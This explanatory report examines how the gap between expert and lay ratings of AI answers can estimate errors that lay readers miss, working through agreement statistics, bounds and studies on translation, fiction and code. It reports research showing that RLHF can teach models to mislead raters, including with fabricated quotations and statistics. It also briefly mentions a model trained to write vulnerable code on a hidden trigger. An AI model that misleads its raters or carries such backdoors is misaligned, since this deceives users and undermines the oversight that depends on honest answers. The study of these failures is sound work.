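# Estimating persuasive errors in AI answers from the gap between expert and lay ratings

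## What expert and lay ratings are meant to reveal

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers to questions in medicine, law, programming and most other fields. Some of these answers are wrong, and many readers lack the training to notice. One proposed way to estimate how often this happens is to have experts and lay people rate the same answers, then treat the difference between their ratings as a measure of the errors that lay people miss.

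In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT questions that patients had put to doctors on a German website, then asked patients and specialist physicians to rate the answers. The physicians flagged some answers as potentially harmful, but the patients rated those about as highly as the others. Seeing the harm could take specialist knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer. Suppose (the wording here is invented) that someone with a painless 3.5 cm gallstone asks whether it has to come out, and reads that stones without symptoms can usually stay where they are. That is sound advice for most stones, but a surgeon would object because of the stone's size, which a patient has no reason to think matters. The 3 cm rule is in published guidelines, but Armbruster and colleagues say that patients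 can't be expected to know it.

### Why approval matters

The obvious worry is that a patient will leave the stone in. A less direct worry is that developers use ratings like these to build the models.

The technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model trained to continue text from the web, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a separate "reward model" to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model generated new responses,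 the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The answers also became more truthful. On tasks where the output should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

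Training on approval can reduce errors, but the contractors' opinion is the procedure's only check on correctness, so the reward model cannot learn to penalise a type of error they cannot see. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in terms of rewards. Developers want correct output, but what they can collect is the approval of human raters, who are usually in a hurry, and they train models on an automatic prediction of that approval. Unless raters reliably catch errors, a model can raise its score with answers that only look right. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. The same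 weakness affects rankings such as Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one. Companies use the resulting scores to evaluate and advertise their products, but the voters are often untrained and anonymous, and may spend about a minute on a comparison.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

In this report, an expert is a rater with the training to judge whether an answer in the field is right, and a lay rater is one without that training. The distinction is relative to the question, so a heart surgeon is a lay rater of advice on tenancy law. It does not depend on how much effort a rater makes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) make much the same distinction for "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than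 they do. Their non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack some crucial skill or piece of knowledge.

To call an answer wrong, a study also needs a reference standard, meaning whatever it treats as the truth. This can be a biopsy for a skin lesion, a test suite for a computer program, or the answer key for an exam question. Often it is only an expert's judgment, in which case an answer counts as wrong if that expert judges it wrong.

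With a reference standard, every answer falls into one of four cells. The numbers below are made up and cover 200 answers, each judged by one lay rater.

| | Lay rater accepts | Lay rater rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is right | 153 | 17 | 170 |
| Answer is wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 177 | 23 | 200 |

The error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong, here 30 of 200, or 15%. The miss rate, which Wen and colleagues call the human false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that lay raters accept, 24 of 30, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that lay raters reject, 17 of 170, or 10%. The missed-error share is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, 24 of 200, or 12%. It equals the error rate times the miss rate.

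The miss rate (the share of errors that lay readers don't catch) and the missed-error share (the share of all answers that contain an error they don't catch) are easy to confuse, and they can move in opposite directions. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 15% to 5%, but the remaining errors are subtle, so the miss rate climbs from 80% to 95%. The missed-error share then falls from 12% to just under 5%. Readers catch a smaller fraction of this model's mistakes, yet fewer of them end up believing something false. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model cares mostly about the missed-error share, but anyone considering lay approval as a training signal should care a good deal about the miss rate when judging whether it is safe.

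The rating gap is the average lay rating, or the share of answers that lay raters accept, minus the expert figure for the same answers. It uses only the totals of a table like this one, but the missed errors are counted in a single cell.

### Missed, persuasive and concealed errors

The term "hidden errors" in AI answers can mean quite different things. The simplest kind is the missed error, where the answer is wrong and the reader accepts it, even if nothing about the answer is artful. Most patients would accept the invented gallstone advice even if it were a single flat sentence, because they don't know the relevant fact about gallstones. The table counts missed errors, whatever their cause.

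A persuasive error is one that readers miss because of how the answer presents it. Wen and colleagues give an example from a reading test, a question about what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. Two versions of a model, one from before RLHF and one from after, gave the same wrong answer. The earlier version's argument was general, while the later version's included a fabricated quotation full of economic figures, and a rater who accepted the answer cited the statistics as a reason. Measuring this influence requires showing people the same wrong answer in a plain and a persuasive form. The persuasion effect is the increase in the miss rate from the first to the second. If a study has ratings of only one form, the effect is unknown, and even a miss rate of 80% could be mostly due to persuasion or not at all.

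A model may also conceal an error on purpose. Researchers have built models that do something like this. Wen and colleagues mention one trained to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They call what RLHF produces "unintended sophistry", but they mean that the developers didn't intend it, which leaves open whether the model has any aim of its own.

Ratings alone cannot show whether a model is concealing something, because raters see only the text. If one model writes a bad paragraph out of ignorance and another writes the identical paragraph because its training rewarded sabotage, experts will rate both paragraphs the same, and so will lay people. Evidence of concealment has to come from other sources, such as the training record, the model's internal states, or its behaviour across situations that give it different reasons to hide something.

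### Measuring how far raters agree

Studies that compare groups of raters usually report how well the raters agree, often as one number. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. In the table above, the lay rater and the reference standard agree on 159 of 200 answers, or 79.5%. A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would score higher, at 85%, because 170 of the answers are right, but would miss every error.

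Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement to expect by chance, p_e:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The chance figure is calculated as if each rater accepted the same number of answers as before, but at random. In the table, the lay rater accepts 88.5% of answers and 85% are correct by the reference standard, so chance agreement is 0.885 × 0.85 + 0.115 × 0.15, or about 0.77, and kappa is 0.11. The rater who accepts everything has a kappa of exactly 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

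*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI paper, reports that in real training data, paid labelers who compared pairs of summaries agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the kappa is roughly 0.46. Agreement among the researchers themselves was not much higher, at about 65% on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, though it rose to 95% when they discussed the cases.

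Kappa is known to fall when one category is rare, even if raters are just as accurate, and this matters here because wrong answers are often rare. A rater who correctly judges 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers gets a kappa of 0.90 if half the answers are wrong. If only 2% are wrong, the same rater gets 0.41, because chance agreement rises to 91% and leaves little room for improvement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) works through cases with 100 items each. Two raters who agree on 85 items get a kappa of 0.70 when they use "yes" and "no" about equally, and 0.32 when "yes" dominates. In the most extreme table, the raters agree on 90 items, all of them "yes", and kappa is −0.05.

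Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, think it is, and recommend the statistician Kilem Gwet's alternative, AC1, whose chance term can never exceed one half. In their study, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials and agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes the reply of Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to achieve when the things being rated are nearly all alike. Recent work on AI is divided in the same way. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, treats a kappa of −0.11 alongside 78.6% exact agreement as a textbook case of the paradox. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*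 (2026), which compares where OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fail at commercial recommendations, finds 95.1% agreement with 93.0% expected by chance, and considers the resulting kappa of 0.29 less misleading than the raw agreement.

Kappa's defenders have the better case when the purpose is to find missed errors, because errors are the rare category and a statistic that stays high while raters overlook them is dangerous. AC1 is 0.73 for the made-up table, even though the lay rater misses four errors in five, and 0.83 for the rater who accepts everything. Something similar seems to have happened in Zec and colleagues' own study. Their evaluators also classified each trial's design, and they concede that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs, yet AC1 was 0.78 while kappa was 0.23. Still, a reader cannot tell from a low kappa whether the raters missed errors,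 raised false alarms, or did fairly well on a set with few errors. The table's four cells show which of these happened, so a study that prints them makes most of the argument over kappa and AC1 unnecessary.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, credit it with handling any number of raters, allowing missing ratings, and working for yes-or-no judgments as well as scales. Researchers often treat 0.80 as reliable and anything under 0.67 as too unreliable to support conclusions, though having most ratings in one category lowers alpha much as it lowers kappa.

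The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores, such as one to five stars. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. If answers truly differ in quality with a variance of 1.0 and the raters add noise with a variance of 0.5, the correlation is 1.0 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the same raters score a batch of answers that are nearly all good, with a true variance of 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.17 even though the raters are no noisier.

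None of these numbers measures whether raters are right. Ten patients who all accept the gallstone advice agree perfectly, whether or not it is correct. Shankar and Bangdiwala call agreement between raters "reliability" and agreement with a gold standard "validity". The intraclass correlation also comes in two versions. If patients give every answer exactly one star more than physicians do, the "consistency" version is 1, because both groups put the answers in the same order with the same spacing. The "absolute agreement" version counts the extra star as disagreement. That extra star is the rating gap, so a study can report excellent consistency between patients and physicians even when the gap between their ratings is large.

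## Turning the difference in ratings into an error rate

Suppose for now that experts are always right, so that an answer is wrong exactly when an expert rejects it. Write e for the error rate, m for the miss rate and a for the false-alarm rate. Experts accept the right answers and nothing else, a share of 1 − e. Lay raters accept most of the right answers, (1 − e)(1 − a), plus the wrong answers they miss, e·m. Subtracting the expert share from the lay share leaves:

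rating gap = e·m − (1 − e)·a

The first term is the missed-error share, which the method is supposed to estimate. The second term is the number of right answers that lay raters reject, as a share of all answers. Each of these rejections cancels one missed error, so the gap equals the missed-error share only if lay raters never reject a right answer. Otherwise the gap is too small.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". The gap is over-reliance minus under-reliance, so a group that does a lot of both can look as discerning as the experts.

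### A gap of zero with 120 missed errors

Take 1,000 made-up answers, of which 200 are wrong. Lay raters accept 120 of the wrong answers and reject 120 of the right ones.

| | Lay rater accepts | Lay rater rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert accepts (right) | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Expert rejects (wrong) | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Both groups accept 800 answers, or 80%, so the gap is zero. Yet 120 answers, or 12%, are missed errors, and the lay raters misjudge 240 answers in all.

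Lay raters can easily reject right answers. A patient with a painless 3.5 cm gallstone who reads that it should be removed may well dismiss the advice as alarmist. Suppose the website adds a warning that AI makes mistakes, and lay raters then reject 200 right answers instead of 120 but miss the same 120 errors. The gap falls to −8 percentage points, which could be mistaken for progress even though lay raters catch no more errors than before.

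The gap also changes with the model's accuracy, even if the raters don't change at all. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for language models that grade answers in place of people. In their illustration, the automatic judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its acceptance rate overstates the accuracy of a model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of a better one. The crossover is at an accuracy of m / (m + a). For the lay raters above, who have a miss rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, that is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. Here are the same raters with three different models:

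| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Rating gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 240 | 90 | +15 points |
| 200 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 135 | −7.5 points |

The gap in the last row is negative because there are now more right answers for lay raters to reject. They still miss 60% of errors, so this does not mean that they are stricter than experts about them.

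### Counting answer by answer

Pairing the lay and expert verdicts on each answer fixes this. The missed-error share is the fraction of all answers that the lay rater accepts and the expert rejects, which in the example is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. The paired ratings also give the miss rate (the lay rater accepts 120 of the 200 answers the expert rejects) and the false-alarm rate (the lay rater rejects 120 of the 800 answers the expert accepts).

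This requires no new ratings if both groups have already rated the same answers, but the two counts of disagreements have to be kept separate, without subtracting one from the other. The usual significance test for paired yes-or-no ratings compares these counts with each other, so it would find no difference with 120 disagreements in each direction.

### Why published averages are not enough

Many studies publish only group averages. If a study reports only that lay raters and experts each accepted 80% of the answers, the results could match the example above, but the two groups could also have agreed about every answer, or lay raters could have accepted all 200 wrong answers and rejected 200 right ones. The missed-error share could be anything from 0% to 20%, and recruiting more raters would not narrow the range.

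*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) analyses the same problem in website experiments. If half the users shown the old design click, and half of those shown the new design click, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. Because each user sees only one design, Kallus proves that the share of users harmed cannot be determined from the data, except in degenerate cases, and derives the tightest possible limits on it. Researchers comparing raters can have both groups read the same answer, which lets them see where the ratings differ, as long as they keep the ratings for each answer and not just the averages.

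Applied to ratings, with L for the share of answers that lay raters accept and E for the share that experts accept, the limits are:

max(0, L − E) ≤ missed-error share ≤ min(L, 1 − E)

A positive rating gap is therefore a lower bound on the missed-error share, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted by lay raters. The upper bound is usually the error rate, since lay raters cannot miss more errors than there are. In the earlier table of 200 answers, lay raters accepted 88.5% and experts 85%, so the averages alone place the missed-error share between 3.5% and 15%. The true share was 12%.

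Averages can still put tight limits on the missed-error share. If experts reject only 2% of answers, the share is at most 2%. If lay raters accept 98% and experts accept 70%, it is between 28% and 30%. A breakdown by topic can also help, because the limits then apply to each topic separately. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are about drug doses and half are about diet. Lay raters accept 420 of the dose answers and experts accept 320, while lay raters accept 380 of the diet answers and experts accept 480. Both overall averages are still 80%, but at least 100 of the dose answers must be missed errors, so the minimum share across all answers rises from 0% to 10%.

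Another option is to borrow the miss rate and false-alarm rate from a smaller set of paired ratings. Lee and colleagues do this for automatic judges, using a correction from 1978 that statisticians developed for imperfect tests. In the notation used here, it is:

e = (1 − a − L) / (1 − a − m)

With a = 0.15, m = 0.60 and L = 0.80, this gives 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%, the correct error rate. Multiplying that by m gives a missed-error share of 12%. A team could have both experts and lay raters rate a few hundred answers, estimate m and a from those ratings, and collect only lay ratings for the rest.

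The correction works only if m and a are the same in both sets, which may not be true of human raters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when these were rarer. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. The effect may differ in size for chatbot answers, because the students were judging cell images and had been told the proportions in advance. But even a moderate rise in the miss rate would distort the estimate. Suppose the model's error rate falls to 10%, and raters, who now see fewer errors, miss 80% of them instead of 60%. The true share of answers with a missed error is 8%, but the correction, still using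 the old miss rate, gives 1.2%.

The correction is undefined when lay raters accept wrong answers as often as right ones, because its denominator is then zero. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a case close to this. They gave people reasoning questions and then advice on some of them. When the advice was a one-line hint naming an answer, they found no advantage for true hints over false ones.

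### Three quantities a study might want

The paired count yields the missed-error share and the miss rate, while the persuasion effect needs an experiment. They inform different decisions.

| Target | Calculation | In the example | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed-error share | Wrong answers accepted, divided by all answers | 12% | Whether to let the public use the model |
| Miss rate | Wrong answers accepted, divided by wrong answers | 60% | Whether lay people can act as a check on the model |
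| Persuasion effect | Miss rate for a persuasive version minus miss rate for a plain version of the same wrong answers | Unknown | Whether to change how the model presents its answers |

A hospital that expects 10,000 patient questions a month can use the 12% to estimate that 1,200 patients will believe something false, and compare that with what they would have believed without the model. The 60% is more useful to a company that relies on a non-specialist employee to review AI output before it goes out.

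A better model can lower the missed-error share and raise the miss rate without becoming more persuasive. Suppose that 100 of the 200 wrong answers are blatant and 100 are subtle, and that lay raters miss 30% of the blatant errors and 90% of the subtle ones. That makes 120 missed errors, as before. A new model fixes 80 of the blatant errors and 20 of the subtle ones. Of the 100 errors left, lay raters miss 6 blatant and 72 subtle ones. The missed-error share has dropped from 12% to 7.8% and the miss rate has risen from 60% to 78%, although each remaining error is as convincing as it was.

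Some kinds of error are easier to spot than others, though the measured difference is only about half as large as in this example. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral scenario, with an error planted in most cases. Readers flagged an error in 69% of the passages that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with fabricated details, but only 39% of those that left out a necessary step. They also flagged 15.5% of the passages with no planted error. If a model stopped contradicting itself but kept skipping steps, its miss rate would therefore rise.

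Complacency could also raise the miss rate. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the possibility that people will stop checking facts altogether once AI is right often enough. This is a journalist's conjecture, but the blood-cell experiments give it some support.

A new model can also get more questions right than an older one and still produce more missed errors, if it gives wrong answers to questions the older one declined. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, sorted the responses of 32 models, up to GPT-4, into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Models trained to follow instructions were correct more often than raw models, but they also gave many more wrong answers because they avoided fewer questions. The people checking the outputs, mostly non-experts, often took wrong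 answers for right ones. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, an old model gets 500 right and 100 wrong and declines 400, while a new one gets 700 right and 250 wrong and declines 50. At a constant miss rate of 60%, missed errors rise from 60 to 150. The models in the paper date from 2020 to 2023, and later ones may decline more sensibly, but researchers still have to state how they count non-answers.

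Since the miss rate can change for all these reasons, a difference between two models' miss rates is weak evidence about how persuasive they are unless their errors are comparable. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by computing the miss rate only on questions that both of their models got wrong, so that neither model was judged on harder questions than the other. The content of the two answers can still differ, because one may contain a fabricated statistic that the other lacks.

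Park and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of presentation by assigning the tone of the reasoning at random and changing only words such as "might" and "definitely". Readers flagged an error in 47.0% of the neutral versions and 40.5% of the confident ones. These figures appear to include passages without planted errors, so the 6.5-point drop combines the persuasion effect, which is readers missing more of the real errors, with a decrease in false alarms.

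That ambiguity is a good reason to test right answers as well as wrong ones. If a fluent explanation makes people accept more answers, right or wrong, it raises the miss rate but lowers the false-alarm rate, and whether it does net harm depends on how often the model is wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, can separate the two effects because its participants saw both correct and incorrect AI verdicts, and the experimenters varied whether an explanation came with them.

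The choice of plain version also affects what the comparison measures. Jones and colleagues found that live conversations in which a model argued for an answer were substantially more persuasive than one-line hints. People who follow a bare hint mostly accept the answer because the model gave it. The conversations persuade more people because of the arguing, which includes reasons and replies to objections as well as style. A developer who wants to know whether softer wording would help needs a narrower comparison, like the one in Park and colleagues' experiment.

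### What the paired count assumes

The paired count is easy to calculate, but its reliability depends on four assumptions about the ratings: both groups rated the same answers, both were asked the same question about them, the reference standard is trustworthy, and the study reports how it combined the raters' scores.

"The same answers" means the same text, shown in the same way. If experts read a bare answer and lay raters read it with a friendly explanation, their disagreement may be about the explanation. Giving each group a separate random sample of the model's answers doesn't work either, because that again leaves only averages to compare.

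Experts and lay raters may be asked different questions, which is easy to overlook. If patients rate whether an answer is helpful and doctors rate whether it is accurate, a patient who approves of a wrong answer has not necessarily missed anything, since an inaccurate answer can still seem kind or clear. The wording of the question can matter a lot. Park and colleagues found that confident language made readers less likely to say that the reasoning contained an error, but had no detectable effect on how far they agreed with the model's judgment or said they would trust it.

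The reference standard determines which row of the table an answer goes into. If an expert rejects a correct answer and a lay rater accepts it, the study wrongly counts the answer as an error that the lay rater missed.

Finally, the rule for combining raters' verdicts can greatly change the result. In the example with a gap of zero, suppose seven lay raters judge each answer independently, each with a 60% chance of missing any given error and a 15% chance of rejecting any given right answer. Averaging their verdicts reproduces the original figures. If the study takes a majority vote instead, the panel misses 71% of the errors, because each member is more likely than not to miss an error, and rejects only about 1% of the right answers. The missed-error share rises from 12% to 14% and the gap from 0 to 13 points, even though the same people read the same answers. In practice, Epping and colleagues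 found that majority votes of seven mostly reduced the students' misses but increased them when cancerous cells were rarest.

Expert ratings also need a rule for combining them, because counting an answer as wrong when any of three experts objects gives a higher error rate than requiring two. Lee and colleagues assume that human raters either agree or settle their disagreements by a protocol fixed in advance, which at least prevents a team from choosing the rule after seeing the results. For lay raters, the right rule depends on who will use the answers. The individual miss rate is relevant for a patient who reads and judges an answer alone. The majority miss rate is appropriate when a vote decides, as when a developer trains a model on majority labels.

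## Expert and crowd ratings of translations, summaries and other text

Researchers in machine translation compared expert and lay judgments of the same text years before ChatGPT appeared. Translation programs had become good enough that untrained readers saw little wrong with their output, so whether a program seemed to match a human translator could depend on who rated it. In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. The team based this claim on scores from bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

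Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, checked the claim with five raters of their own. Two were professional translators. The other three were bilingual language-technology researchers with no translation qualification, so they were not typical members of the public. For each Chinese sentence, the raters ranked three English translations, one by a human, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google Translate. The team converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for rating game players from their wins and losses. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 2.2 and Microsoft's 1.2 when professionals did the ranking. When non-experts did, the scores were 1.3 and 0.9, and the difference between the two translations was not statistically significant.

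The professionals also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did. Their kappa was 0.254, while the three pairs of non-experts had kappas of 0.057, 0.135 and 0.195. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), on a language of northeast India, reports a wider difference. Kappa was 0.67 between two trained raters and 0.13 for an untrained native speaker, though the lower figure comes from one person rating 50 sentences.

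Toral and colleagues conclude that non-experts are more tolerant of machine errors. Noise could explain some of the result, because TrueSkill scores move closer together when raters choose partly at random. The professionals' scores span 5.7 points from the human translation down to Google's, and the non-experts' scores span 3.6, which is 37% less. The gap between the human and Microsoft translations is 63% smaller for the non-experts than for the professionals. Random choices should shrink both gaps by roughly the same proportion, so the non-experts probably did overlook or forgive something in Microsoft's version. The paper's examples are less helpful, because they show errors in the human translation. One human version contained "Los Angles" and left out the words "downtown" and "history". Both professionals ranked it below Microsoft's, but two of the non-experts called the two equal,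 so their leniency favoured the human translation in this case.

### Professionals and crowd workers on one scale

A larger study came three years later. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, took translations from a 2020 competition and had professional translators mark every error in them. A major error cost five points and most minor ones cost one. The team also asked other professionals and a group of crowd workers to score the same translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Both groups therefore judged the same text on the same scale, which makes the rating gap easy to read. These are some of the average scores for English to German:

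| Translation | Crowd | Professionals | Rating gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| Human translation, heavily paraphrased | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |

Crowd workers gave average scores of about 5 in every row, failing to distinguish good translations from worse ones. Generosity alone doesn't explain this, because it would produce a similar gap in every row, and the gap grows as the professionals' scores fall. Random noise is also an unlikely explanation, because it would mostly cancel out in averages over more than a thousand passages. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the crowd workers were unable to see the errors or didn't look for them.

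The crowd and the professionals also ranked the translations differently. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first out of ten and the two human translations second and seventh. The professionals ranked both human translations above all the machine translations, whether they gave scores or marked errors. The errors they marked averaged 3.4 and 3.6 points per passage for the human translations and at least 5.0 for each machine translation.

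Crowd workers can also be too harsh. The paraphrased human translation deliberately departed from the original's wording. The professionals still preferred it to every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because those are easier to check. The bias isn't limited to crowds, since a mix of researchers and translators ranked the paraphrase last of ten in the competition's official evaluation. Marking down a correct but unusual translation is a false alarm, so it lowers the rating gap.

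### Expertise or effort

Professionals in these studies often had more time and better pay than the people they were compared with. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, collected new ratings of English-to-Russian translations by 2024 systems, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. They compared three groups:

| Raters | Errors marked per passage | Median minutes per passage |
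| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional translators | 4.66 | 6.31 |
| In-house evaluators, fluent in English, no translation degree required | 3.34 | 2.46 |
| The competition's official annotators | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The in-house evaluators followed nearly the same procedure as the official annotators, but they spent four times as long and marked five times as many errors, without needing a translation degree. If a study had compared only the professionals with the official annotators, the whole difference would have looked like an effect of expertise. How closely people read seems to matter for fiction too. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 readers compared human and AI translations of recent novels. They couldn't reliably tell which was which, and their preference for the human versions was statistically significant only when they read closely.

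Professionals also miss many of each other's errors. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists independently mark errors in 600 translations from the 2024 and 2025 competitions. They used the errors two of the linguists marked as the reference standard. The third linguist found 46.8% of these errors. Russian speakers with advanced English but no translation training found 39.3% when they saw two translations together and 31.8% when they saw one at a time. The competitions' annotators found 12.3%.

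By that standard, the untrained raters had a miss rate of 61% to 68%, compared with 53% for a professional. Only about 8 to 15 percentage points of the untrained raters' miss rate are therefore associated with their lack of training. The rest is disagreement that the study would have recorded with any rater. Some of that disagreement concerns trivial flaws, since the third linguist found 65.3% of the serious errors, but the linguist still missed about a third of them. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), which covers 70 language pairs, reports similar disagreement. Two rounds of human annotation scored only 0.36 out of 1 for overlap in the errors marked, and 0.18 or less for agreement on which passages had no errors.

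### When nobody is wrong

Expert and lay readers can disagree about a short piece of fiction even though, unlike a translation, it usually can't be wrong, so the gap between their ratings shouldn't be read as an error rate. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by human writers and AI models. When the models had only been prompted to imitate an author, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with odds of nearly eight to one on quality, while the general readers preferred the AI's, with odds of almost two to one.

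The gap can also close without anyone correcting a mistake. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that the difference between trained and lay readers' preferences on quality fell from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after the researchers fine-tuned the models on particular authors' books. Trained readers moved 44.9 points towards the AI writing, and lay readers moved 12.9. Trained readers may have moved more because fine-tuning removed clichés and awkward phrases that had put them off.

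In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, the trained readers also agreed with each other about quality more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08. This difference is bigger than the one Toral and colleagues found for translation. The trained readers may have agreed more only because studying the same subject taught them to like the same things.

### Factual errors in assertive text

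Judgements about facts depend less on taste. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to check news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for specific kinds of error, including factual ones. The texts were written by 2023 models such as Llama 2 and Cohere's Command. For some outputs, the model had a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. Several crowd workers judged each output, and the researchers generally took the most common verdict. The three researchers then checked 300 of the outputs themselves, and their verdicts served as the "expert" ones. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group marked a factual error, excluding refusals.

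| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers | Shortfall (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 |

As the text became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowd found fewer. If both groups had judged exactly the same outputs, these averages would mean that the crowd missed at least 43% of the errors in the cautious text, 79% in the ordinary text and 91% in the assertive text. These minimums are approximate because the researchers checked only some of the outputs that the crowd judged.

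The exact figures are open to doubt because the researchers had designed the experiment and knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Their sample was also small. Spread over five writing styles (the other two varied the complexity of the language), 300 outputs is about 60 each, so 20.3% and 24.6% probably correspond to about 12 and 14 outputs with errors. The difference between cautious and assertive text is larger, but it doesn't isolate the persuasion effect, because the model wrote new content for each style. Hosking and colleagues note that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Park and colleagues' experiment with confident wording is better evidence that tone itself makes a difference.

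Still, most of the shortfall looks like missed errors. Crowd workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for checking two responses for seven kinds of error, which pays for less than three minutes at the median hourly rate the paper gives. Their general impression of a response also affected their verdicts. The team included some responses to the wrong prompt, and crowd workers marked these as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. So some of the errors the crowd marked were probably false alarms, which would mean it missed even more of the real ones.

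### Programmers who could run the code

Programmers can test an answer instead of just reading it, which should help them catch errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and labelled its answers sentence by sentence using the site's accepted answers and official documentation. Their standard was strict, since a misused technical term was enough to count an answer as wrong.

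The team then gave 12 programmers, mostly students, 20 minutes to judge pairs of ChatGPT and human answers. They could search the web and run the code, and all of them tested at least part of an answer, but they still overlooked the errors in incorrect answers 39% of the time. When the researchers asked why, seven mentioned explanations that seemed logical and thorough, readable solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise.

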